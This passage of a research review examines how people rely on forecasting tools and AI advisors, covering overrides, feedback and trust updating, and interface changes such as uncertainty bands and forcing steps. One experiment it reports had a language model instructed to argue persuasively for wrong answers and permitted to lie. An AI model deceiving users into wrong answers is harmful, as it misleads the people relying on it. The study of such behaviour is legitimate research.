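Employers may have good reason to discourage overrides if employees' changes make forecasts worse. In the 2007 study, adjustments at the three companies other than the retailer reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward adjustments moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning only upward adjustments at these companies would have reduced the error by over 20 points.

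That figure probably overstates the benefit of a ban. Percentage errors can be much larger for forecasts that are too high than for those that are too low. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of 300 is wrong by 200%, while even a forecast of zero is wrong by only 100%. Fildes and Goodwin also calculated the benefit in hindsight, and they accept that a total ban would be unrealistic in most companies. Someone has to raise the forecast before a big promotion that the software doesn't know about. Staff who aren't allowed to adjust forecasts openly might also do so through the software's settings.

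The finding that upward adjustments do more harm than downward ones is better supported. The pharmaceutical company appears to be one of the four companies, so the two studies aren't independent. But a forecaster at an American medical equipment company told Goodwin and colleagues that upward adjustments, which made up two-thirds of the total there, generally increased errors, while downward ones reduced them.

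A rule should also depend on what the adjusted number is for. The retailer's forecasters were often estimating how much stock would prevent shortages, not how much the company would probably sell. Their upward changes raised the sales forecast's average error from 32% to 65%, but an employer who banned them for that reason might have left the shelves empty.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) provides the best evidence for the employer in Allegheny County. It compares decisions about neglect reports before and after the county introduced the tool. Staff investigated fewer families unnecessarily and missed fewer children at risk after the change, judged by which children courts later removed from home. The fall in missed cases came from the highest-scoring reports, which staff must investigate unless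 a supervisor approves an exception. The gap between investigation rates for reports involving Black and White children also narrowed, from 11 percentage points to about eight. An employer may value that consistency as well as accuracy.

This supports the county's policy, but it can't separate the effects of the rule and the score, since the county introduced them together. Other changes over the same period may also have contributed. Removal from home also isn't the same as the immediate danger screeners were trying to judge. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that won the contract to develop the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

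A trial of a similar tool seems to weaken the case for compulsion. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave child-protection teams access to a risk score for some of 4,681 cases. The teams were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores were available to the teams, although the teams didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. The score seems to have helped them notice other information, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring the teams to investigate every case above a certain score probably wouldn't have improved results.

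These workers didn't rate their tool poorly, so the trial doesn't show how doubters behave. No hospital or electricity control room study from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine poor staff ratings of a predictive tool with a log of its use. Even in such a log, frequent use wouldn't necessarily mean that staff followed the tool, since the teams in this trial consulted the score often but didn't simply follow it.

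The case for limiting overrides is stronger when employees have little information that the tool lacks. Child-protection teams had details from the latest report that weren't available to the tool. The pharmaceutical managers sometimes had extra information, but they also adjusted forecasts in response to random movements in sales. An employer can find out which kind of override is more common by comparing the original and adjusted forecasts with actual outcomes. Barely half of the organisations that Goodwin and colleagues surveyed do this.

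## When does feedback let people correct their reliance?

People can learn to rely less on a bad advisor if they get prompt, clear feedback on whether its advice was right. Without that feedback, they may follow an advisor that is always wrong as readily as one that is always right. Even with feedback, they correct their reliance only partly, and the outcomes they see at work can mislead them about the forecast's accuracy.

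### An advisor that was always wrong

The most direct evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments (the hypotheses and analysis plans were published in advance). Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. Participants then discussed five of these questions with an advisor, usually by typed chat, and could change their answer after each conversation.

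In the first experiment, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, true or false. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some of the 123 students, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. Students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the advisor argued against whatever the student had answered.

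Students whose advisor had been wrong four times in a row later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and how often it was incorrect at 5.6 out of 7. Yet 61% of them adopted its answer to the final question. A better record increased adoption, to 80% for the advisor that had been right half the time and 95% for the one that had always been right.

The 61% overstates the advisor's influence because of which question came last. The first four questions were ones the student had answered most confidently, while the last was one she had been least sure about, with an average confidence of 21% on a scale where 0 is a pure guess. Someone that unsure might well change her answer without any advice. Jones and colleagues put the chance of this at (1 − confidence) ÷ 2, or about 40%, so the advisor's influence is closer to 20 percentage points than to 61. On the fourth question, only 35% of the students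 who disagreed with the always-wrong advisor adopted its answer. The group was also small, at about 36 people, so the true figure for the final question could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 77%.

Some students may even have had good reason to switch. Suppose a student expects the advisor to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen it answer 8 out of 10 questions correctly. After four errors, she would expect it to be right 8 times out of 14, or 57% of the time. A confidence of 21% means that she gives her own answer about a 60% chance of being right. Together, these estimates give the advisor's answer a 47% chance of being right, which is nearly even. If her initial belief had been twice as firm, as if she had seen 16 correct answers out of 20, that chance would be 57%, and she should switch.

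The low ratings suggest that students thought less of the advisor than this. But they gave those ratings after the final question, so we don't know what they thought when they made the decision. The ratings are also group averages, and the students who followed the advisor may have been the ones who rated it highest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 61% of students followed an advisor they already considered unreliable.

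### The same advisor without feedback

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers. This time the advisor's record made no difference. The third experiment tested the effect of feedback more strictly by randomly assigning 420 students to receive it or not. It also made persuasion harder by using the question each student had been most confidently right about as the final question, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often people adopted an AI advisor's answer to the final question after a conversation.

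| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students unsure of their answer) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (students unsure of their answer) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (students sure, and right) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (students sure, and right) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (people mostly sure, half of them right) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

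In the third experiment, feedback clearly let students respond to the advisor's record. Chance could easily explain the gap between 48% and 38%, but not the much larger gap between 67% and 21%.

Feedback also made some students easier to mislead. Among students whose advisor had always been right until then, 67% of those with feedback gave up a correct answer that they had been sure of, compared with 38% of those without. They had correctly learned that the advisor had been reliable, which made them more likely to accept the advisor's first wrong answer. An operator with a good forecasting tool has the same problem. She has good reason to follow the tool because of its record, but she can't tell from that record which day the tool will be wrong.

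Students without feedback still noticed some of the bad advice. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong advisor as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7). In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. But they hadn't become more sceptical by the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

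The fourth experiment compared an AI advisor, GPT-5, with human advisors. All 263 decision-makers, recruited online, received feedback. A perfect record helped the AI a great deal (90% against 55%) but made no clear difference for human advisors (51% against 45%). In the first conversation, before the AI had any record, people adopted its answer in 83% of disagreements. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and falls when people see errors, although the third experiment suggests that confirmed successes can also strengthen it.

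These were short encounters, with five conversations in one session and no payment for correct answers. Both models are now old, and the researchers told them to persuade people and allowed them to lie. A sales forecast involves no back-and-forth, so the closest comparison is a group in the third experiment who saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. With feedback, 25% followed the hint after a perfect record and 6% after a very poor one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The pattern is the same as in the conversations, but people followed the hints much less.

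Numerical advice may be easier to judge without feedback than advice on two-choice questions. Jones and colleagues describe a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the dates of historical events and learned to tell good advisors from bad ones without seeing the answers. An advisor who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously wrong, even to someone who doesn't know the correct date. Similarly, a stock planner would notice a forecast of ten times last year's sales, but probably not one that was 15% too high.

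### When outcomes are a fair test of a forecast

In the experiments, the correct answer appeared immediately and nobody could dispute it. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life may come late, depend on many other causes, or never come. An operator can learn from outcomes if they arrive soon, show clearly whether the forecast was right, include the cases where she rejected it, and don't depend on how she responded to the forecast.

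Even when people learn the outcome quickly, it can be hard to tell from it whether the forecast was good. If a tool gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been accurate, because days with a 70% chance of rain should stay dry three times in ten. A gig driver who earns less than the tool predicted may have received a bad forecast or turned down too many orders.

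Rejecting a forecast can hide whether it was right. Suppose a tool predicts sales of 140 units, but the planner orders 100 and sells them all. Her records show sales of 100, so her own figure looks perfect and the tool's looks 40% too high, even if customers wanted 140. If she had ordered 140 and sold 100, the unsold stock would have shown that the tool was wrong. She can therefore discover that she trusted it too much, but not too little. Bad luck early on can also mislead people. A tool that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, has a 9% chance of being wrong on both of its first two uses, and someone who gives up on it then may never learn that she was unlucky.

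Reliance is hardest to correct when a forecast leads people to prevent what it predicts. For example, a grid controller's tool might warn of a power shortage on 40 days out of 200. If she did nothing, a shortage would follow 30 of those warnings, so the warnings are right 75% of the time. When she responds by starting reserve plants, she prevents four out of five shortages.

| Warnings she acts on | Shortages she sees on the 40 days | How often the warnings seem right |
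|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 75% |
| Half, chosen at random | 18 | 45% |
| All | 6 | 15% |

The warnings are equally good in every row, but they look worse the more she acts on them. If she judges the tool by what she sees, she may decide that 85% of its warnings are false and stop acting on them. Shortages will then follow three-quarters of the warnings, and she will start trusting the tool again. If her reserve plants prevented every shortage, every warning would look false.

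Decisions can also make a bad forecast look good. If the tool predicts sales of 60 and the planner orders 60 and sells out, the forecast looks exactly right, even if customers would have bought more. The Allegheny County risk score may look accurate for a similar reason, if the investigations it prompts make the removals it predicts more likely.

The controller can avoid the trap by scoring the forecast against something her action doesn't change. Starting a reserve plant doesn't alter demand, so she can compare demand with the capacity she would have had without the reserves, and count the days when demand would have exceeded it. If she instead asks the public to use less electricity, as ERCOT did on 14 June 2021, the appeal may change demand, so she would also need to estimate its effect.

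A short decision horizon brings the outcome sooner but doesn't solve these other problems. The table would be the same whether the warnings came two hours or two months ahead. The planner who sells out on Friday knows that day that she sold 100 units, but not how many she could have sold. People who make short-range decisions usually make more of them, which helps average out luck. But if the outcomes are misleading, seeing 250 of them a year will only make the planner surer of the wrong conclusion.

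### How trust moves after successes and failures

When outcomes are clear, trust generally rises a little after each success and falls further after each failure. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a study in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days. A pump failed twice in 60 trials. Trust climbed slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply each time it failed. Lee and Moray's model predicts trust from its previous level, the plant's output and whether a fault has occurred.

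Yang and colleagues studied what happens when errors are common. In each of 40 rounds, 75 participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw the recommendation of an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Depending on the participant's own answers, trust rose by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points after good advice and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after bad advice, so one piece of bad advice offset about three pieces of good advice.

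This doesn't necessarily mean that people are unfair to the tool. Someone who expects it to be right 75% of the time should be more surprised by an error than by a success. Suppose she always moves her expectation a tenth of the way towards what just happened, counting a success as 100 and an error as 0. From 75, a success takes her up by 2.5 points and an error takes her down by 7.5. The error counts three times as much, but with three successes for every error, her expectation stays near 75. (A trust rating isn't a probability, so this shows only that the imbalance could be reasonable.)

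Yang and colleagues also found a reaction that is harder to justify. When participants' first answer was right and the aid's was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer, but by 3.7 if they kept their own. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases. A grid controller might similarly keep trusting a forecast that misses by 1,500 MW on a day with plenty of spare capacity, but lose trust in it after an identical miss on a day when capacity is tight. The second miss has worse consequences, but it is no better a guide to how large the next one will be.

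Whether a single error can outweigh a long record depends on how people combine new evidence with old. Someone who has seen a tool get 95 of 100 forecasts right, and weighs them all equally, will lower her estimate of its accuracy from 95% to 94% after one more error. Someone who always moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards the latest result will drop from 95% to 76%, and will need about seven correct forecasts in a row to return to 95%. This second person will overreact to bad luck if the tool is stable, but will notice quickly if an update has broken it.

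A newer model that Yang and colleagues discuss describes trust with a beta distribution, which one can think of as a tally of successes and a tally of failures. As the tallies grow, each new event changes trust less, so trust stabilizes. This fits the simulated factory described earlier, where errors damaged trust less as people gained experience.

### Why a confident error does so much damage

People can learn more from some errors than from others. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied this with 200 people recruited online. Participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, along with its confidence. They said whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. Both colours had the same number of dots, so people could only succeed by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time. It was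 overconfident for one group and underconfident for another, and for a third its confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy. For a fourth group, it was right more often when its confidence was low.

People learned quickly. With the overconfident AI, they judged 55% of cases correctly in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which each person has a level of baseline trust, b, and a sensitivity to the AI's confidence, w:

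log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. After each trial, the person's surprise is the difference between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the probability she expected. She changes b in proportion to the surprise, and w in proportion to the surprise times the log-odds of the stated confidence. She can change them at different rates after successes and errors.

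Suppose a user starts with b and w both at 0.6, close to the model's estimates for the first trial, and learns at the average rates in the overconfident group. The AI says it is 90% sure of something. The model gives these results:

| | She expects it to be right when it says 90% | She expects it to be right when it says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 87% | 65% |
| After it proves right | 91% | 65% |
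| After it proves wrong | 79% | 55% |

The confident error makes her doubt even the AI's cautious judgements, while a confident success raises her trust in them almost not at all. This is one way a vivid mistake can reduce trust more than its share of the record would suggest. But in the experiment's underconfident group, baseline trust changed faster after successes, which were more informative there, so people weren't simply biased against the AI. Li and Steyvers take this as evidence that people learn most from the outcomes that reveal most about the AI.

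The reversed AI was much harder to learn, although its confidence was just as informative to anyone who noticed the pattern. In the group with this AI, 44% of participants still judged 60% or fewer of the cases correctly in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Operators at work will probably learn more slowly, because participants in all the groups had instant feedback and no opinion of their own to defend.

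### Beliefs that don't seem to move

People often report no change in their opinion of a tool after seeing whether it was right. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each used an AI 30 times, for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After learning whether the AI had been right, participants rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating didn't change. It was more likely to change when the outcome was more surprising.

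Earlier analysis had suggested that people update only about half as much as they should under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. When Biswas and colleagues looked only at cases where the rating changed, the update was about 95% of the Bayesian amount. The overall average therefore combines many ratings that didn't change with a few that changed a lot. The 95% figure doesn't show that people are nearly ideal learners, because leaving out the cases with no change is bound to raise it.

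Rounding may explain some of the unchanged ratings. A person whose 80% expectation rests on the equivalent of ten past cases should move to 82% after a success and 73% after an error. If she rounds to the nearest five, she will still report 80% after the success but will drop to 75% after the error. Rounding probably doesn't explain every case, though. People whose ratings never moved in 30 trials had seen outcomes as surprising as those other people saw, and by the end of a task their ratings were an average of 30 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 for other people.

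*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people carry their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next, and treats this as a departure from rationality. Some carryover seems reasonable if systems that are good at one task tend to be good at others. But it is a mistake for a planner to stop using a good delivery forecast because the same supplier's sales forecast failed.

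### Comparing one's own record with the tool's

To decide when to use a tool, an operator needs to know how often it is right, how often she would be right without it, and in which cases. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) asked students to say whether a field of dots was moving left or right. The students got about 95% of the easy displays right and did barely better than chance on the hard ones. An algorithm was right 70% of the time on both, and the researchers told them so. The best strategy was to ignore it on easy displays and follow it on hard ones.

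Students asked for the algorithm's recommendation more often on hard displays than on easy ones, though still not often enough. In the second experiment, 162 students could get the recommendation by waiting one second. They asked for it on about 8% of easy displays. On hard ones, they asked 40% of the time if they had practised on hard displays and 30% if they hadn't. Practice didn't make them better at the task, but it showed them how bad they were at it. Regular summaries of their own accuracy made no overall difference.

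In the third experiment, all 65 students saw their own accuracy beside the algorithm's after each block of 80 displays. They asked for help on about half of the hard displays and 14% of the easy ones, and their requests on hard displays increased over time. This pattern is consistent with the comparison helping, but the experiment can't show that it did, because there was no group without the comparison and the researchers had also introduced a bonus for doing well on hard displays. Students still got only 64% of the hard displays right, although they would have got about 70% right by always following the algorithm. Telling half of them that this was the best strategy produced no clear improvement in their average accuracy.

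Liang and colleagues also found that students who saw the algorithm make mistakes early didn't clearly use it less afterwards. They suggest this is because students knew from the start that it would be wrong 30% of the time. An operator who expects some errors may be less likely to abandon a tool when it makes one.

A planner could make the same comparison at work by writing down her estimate each week before looking at the tool's. Suppose that after a year the tool was closer in 28 of 40 ordinary weeks, and she was closer in 9 of 12 weeks with a promotion. If the two were equally good, the tool would do at least this well in ordinary weeks less than 1% of the time, so she has good reason to follow it in those weeks. Her lead in promotion weeks is less certain, because luck alone would produce one at least that large about 7% of the time. She would have missed the difference if she had looked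 only at the overall record, in which the tool was closer in 31 of 52 weeks.

More feedback isn't always better. Liang and colleagues describe experiments by Arkes and colleagues in which people judged from three grades whether a student had earned honours. They had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and some were told that most people couldn't beat it. Most departed from the rule anyway and did worse than if they had followed it. People departed from it more when they received feedback. Perhaps when the rule failed, they were tempted to look for a pattern in errors that they couldn't predict.

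### Learning the task from the tool

People can also benefit from advice without learning whether it was right, because it improves their own later estimates. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) asked students to estimate quantities such as the distance by air between two European capitals. Students gave a first estimate, saw another person's, and could then revise their own. The researchers never told them the true distances, and tested whether their first estimates for new pairs of cities improved.

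In one experiment, each of 160 students got advice from either the best or the worst of 76 earlier participants. The average error of students' first estimates fell from about 62% to 34% with the best advisor and didn't change significantly with the worst. Telling students how good their advisor was made no clear difference. Across the three experiments, Schultze and colleagues attribute at least three-quarters of the benefit of good advice to students learning to make better first estimates, and the rest to students moving their estimates towards the advice they had just seen.

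This probably happened because students had a poor sense of scale and picked up a better one from the advice. An experienced planner already knows roughly how much she sells, so she has less to learn in this way. The worst advisor may also have done little harm because his estimates were so implausible, with an average error of 146%. A tool whose forecasts are consistently 15% too high would be much easier to believe, and a planner might gradually adopt its bias.

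This makes it harder to keep a fair record. After a year with the tool, the planner's first estimates may contain much of what she learned from it, so they no longer show how well she would do if she had never used it. If she has adopted its habits, her errors will also be more like the tool's, and she will gain less from combining her estimates with its forecasts.

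## Which changes to tools and procedures improve reliance?

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications on attempts to match people's trust in automated systems to what the systems could do. Displays of uncertainty, confidence or recent reliability often helped, though some increased people's workload. Explanations helped in some studies and made no difference in others. None of the publications reported a field study, and only a few included expert participants. In most, success meant that people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one, which can happen even when they trust both far too much. Only 18 measured whether people relied on the system more or less than they should have.

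Raees and Papangelis's later review of 22 studies found much the same for behaviour. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Not all five harmful results came from attempts to improve reliance, since the harmful influences listed in the review include difficult tasks and a poor impression of the AI.

### Why following a tool less often isn't enough

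Many interventions only make people follow a tool less often. The operator with 100 days of forecasts followed her tool in 60% of their disagreements, both on the 30 days when it was right and on the 20 days when it was wrong, and ended with 66 correct answers. Suppose a warning cuts this rate to 30% without telling her anything about individual days. She now follows wrong advice on 6 days instead of 12, and a researcher could report that the warning halved her overreliance. But she also follows right advice on only 9 days instead of 18, so her correct answers fall to 63.

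*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment with a similar result. The 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images, saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice carried a disclaimer, had its uncertain parts highlighted or left the answer implicit. These changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't make reliance more appropriate. In some contexts, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

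*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates people's willingness to follow advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. It analyses more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake reviews and rearrests. When people disagreed with an AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. A warning would lower both figures, although people were already rejecting two-thirds of the correct advice.

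Someone who already calls a tool inaccurate learns little from a general warning that it is. Such a warning may not help other people much either, since a low stated accuracy made no clear difference in the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues. But someone who doubts the tool may gain a lot from learning which forecasts are bad, as the operator could have learned by watching the weather.

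### Showing how reliable each forecast is

A display can show how uncertain a forecast is with a band around it, a grade or a confidence figure. If a tool forecasts that a hospital shift will need eight nurses, with a band from seven to nine, the planner can schedule nine. If the band runs from four to twelve, she has a reason to keep someone on call.

This works only if she can read the uncertainty band. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts. The prototype forecast how much care a ward would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. Everyone used it with and without uncertainty bands, then with the bands and a view of how the previous month's forecasts had turned out.

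In all three versions, participants were very good at finding the days that needed a change of plan. They were much worse at reading the bands, although an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. When asked which days had the most certain forecast of care, they scored 0.38 out of 1 with the bands alone and 0.28 with past performance added. The score penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen ones. The bands also reduced participants' average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7.

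Lower confidence can be an improvement when people were overconfident, but in this study it came without better understanding or better answers. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit their questions and didn't follow any schedule to see whether the ward had enough nurses. The study therefore shows that working planners can misread a common display, but not how much a well-understood one would help them.

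Simple reliability scores may be easier to use. Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, showed ten construction professionals optimistic, moderate and pessimistic cost forecasts for a renovation. Without reliability scores, six said they couldn't estimate the cost and the other four chose the moderate forecast. With the scores, only two couldn't give an estimate, and four chose a forecast according to how reliable it seemed. The scores made experts more willing to use forecasts they had little confidence in. The researchers couldn't tell whether the estimates were any better, because there was no real project to compare them with.

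A figure that only looks like a reliability score can be less useful. In the third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, seeing how similar the software rated two faces improved people's performance by about 1%, and only when the software was right. The rating measures how similar the faces are, not how likely the software is to be right. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing an AI's confidence significantly improved people's reliance, while explanations in words or pictures did not. But confidence figures have to be accurate. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study in which unreliable cues led people to trust a system too much.

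When the information appears also matters. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, described by Fröhlich and colleagues, pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the system's confidence updated as conditions changed made more accurate decisions than those who saw only its overall reliability. In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada, covered by Wischnewski and colleagues, people saw a cue only when they were relying on a system too much or too little. They did better than people who saw reliability information all the time.

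These results don't settle which display is best. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), which discusses displays that list a set of possible answers, warns against drawing general conclusions from any single experiment. But of all the changes to a tool, adding information about individual forecasts has the best chance of helping someone who already calls the tool inaccurate. It can help them judge whether Tuesday's forecast is more reliable than Wednesday's, instead of criticizing every forecast alike. An uncertainty band that is equally wide every day only confirms their belief that the tool is inaccurate.

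### Asking for the operator's own estimate first

A planner who writes down her own estimate before she sees the forecast can compare it with the tool's and see how far she then moves towards the forecast, but the forecast can still influence her. In experiments by Schultze and colleagues on useless advice, people gave their own estimates first and still moved towards the advice.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes requiring accountants to record their conclusion, main evidence and confidence before the software shows them a language model's answer. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people stick to a wrong first answer.

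A small study of doctors provides weak evidence that the order of work affects reliance. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists used an AI in a serial workflow that built on hypotheses they already had, while six other doctors worked alongside it from the start. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in both groups, but the doctors with prior hypotheses ended up agreeing with the AI more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had clung to their first answers. However, all three of the less experienced doctors were in the group that used the AI from the start, so the order of work may not explain the difference.

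Berger and colleagues go further by never showing the AI's answer to the people making the judgment. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they don't, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this procedure with judgments that people had already made without AI. In all ten datasets, the procedure was right more often than people who received the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

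Much of this gain came from choosing the AI's answer more often. In disagreements, the second person chose the AI's answer 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. That helped because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. Based on these averages, following the AI in every disagreement would have worked about as well, although this varied between datasets.

The procedure can also help when the tool is worse than the people. If each person is right with probability p, the tool is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent, then

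chance of a correct decision = p² + 2p(1 − p)a

If people are right 70% of the time and the tool is right 60% of the time, the procedure gives the right answer 74% of the time. It suits staff who doubt the tool, because nobody has to decide how far to trust it. But the gain shrinks if people and the tool make the same mistakes. The procedure also needs a second person whenever the first disagrees with the tool, which would be 46% of cases in this example and was between 22% and 49% in the datasets. A workplace trial is still needed to test whether people judge as carefully when they know a colleague may settle the case.

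### Adding a deliberate step before acceptance

Asking for a first estimate is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people before they can accept advice without thinking. Others make people wait for the advice or go through a checklist. These techniques come from fields such as aviation and medicine, where doctors may take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis.

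*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, is the best-known test of such steps with AI advice. The steps reduced overreliance significantly more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. They most helped people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. The designs also traded off how well people performed against how much they liked and trusted the system. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, and too much interruption can add to mental load and worsen performance.

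The effect doesn't appear in every experiment, and the people who most need an interruption may be the least likely to use it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

Delaying a tool's recommendation can cause people to miss it when time is short. In the timed medical cases of *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), one display showed the AI's recommendation only after a voice had finished describing the patient. In 134 of 408 decisions with this display, participants moved on before the recommendation appeared, and 103 of the missed recommendations were correct. The delay also had some benefit, since several participants said they reconsidered when the recommendation contradicted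 their first decision.

These steps are meant for people who accept advice too easily, so they may not suit a planner who already doubts the tool. If she rejects good forecasts, she would do better to ask why a forecast might be right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment based on this idea, in which people with little trust in an AI see reasons for its answer and people with a lot of trust see reasons against it. Another planner may move towards bad forecasts without meaning to. If anchoring works by bringing supporting reasons to mind, thinking longer about a high forecast could move her even closer to it, unless the step also prompts her to consider why sales might be low.

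### Giving people evidence they can check

An explanation shows a planner why the tool predicts high sales, for example because of a promotion, while evidence lets her check whether the facts behind the prediction are correct. If the forecast links to the promotions calendar, she can see in seconds that the company has cancelled the promotion.

*AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For most planners, checking an explanation that lists forty weighted factors would take at least as much effort as making the forecast themselves.

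People look at evidence when it is easy to open. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, two documents were a click away on the same screen. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim they judged, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies where people had to follow links to other sites, only 10% to 28% followed them. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking. Among participants without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with them. But every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much that access improved their decisions.

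Rollwagen and colleagues found something similar when they tracked the eye movements of hospital staff reviewing an AI's suggested shift changes. When the suggestions came with explanations, staff looked more at the suggestions and less at the shift plan, where they could have checked them. The share of time they spent looking at the plan fell from 71% to 64%. They accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without explanations.

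AI assistants often give users nothing to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges between people and assistants such as ChatGPT. Among answers that contained something a user could check, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. More material isn't always better, though. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people made more accurate decisions when an algorithm picked out the most informative parts of a language model's analysis. In a follow-up experiment, other groups saw the same number of parts, and the results suggest that which parts people saw mattered more than how many.

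Evidence that people can check suits those who doubt a tool, since the fact-checkers who trusted the AI least used the documents most. Such evidence is of limited use with forecasts, because nobody can look up future demand. A grid controller can find out that the forecast has missed a power plant's closure, but no document will reveal a random error in advance.

### Letting people change a forecast a little

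A 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests that people may be more willing to use an algorithm they can adjust, so a company could let planners change a forecast by a limited amount. The limit would also reduce the harm their changes could do.

How tight the limit should be depends on whether the planner or the tool is more accurate. Suppose a planner wants to replace every forecast with her own estimate, but the company limits how far she can move it. Her errors and the tool's are unbiased, independent and normally distributed. The table gives the typical error of the final forecast.

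| Largest change allowed | Tool's error 15, hers 10 | Tool's error 10, hers 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 units | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| 10 units | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 units | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 15.0 |

A limit of 10 units works fairly well in both cases because it forces the planner to combine her judgment with the tool's forecast when they disagree strongly. That makes it a sensible start for a company that doesn't know whether the planner or the tool is better. If she is right that the tool is inaccurate, a very tight limit stops her from correcting most of its errors. A tight limit is also dangerous when she knows about an event that the tool has missed. A planner who hears that a competitor's factory has burned down may need to change the forecast by 200 units, so the company should allow larger changes when she can give a reason that a colleague can check.

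The Dietvorst study can't show how people behave when their careers depend on their forecasts. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show why this could matter. If overriding an algorithm is a sign of skill, less skilled workers have a reason to override it too. Their forecasts can then be worse than the algorithm's, even though they have seen what it predicted. A limit would make these overrides smaller but wouldn't remove the reason for them. An employer could weaken that reason by judging workers on whether their changes improved the forecast.

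### Correcting known bias before anyone sees the forecast

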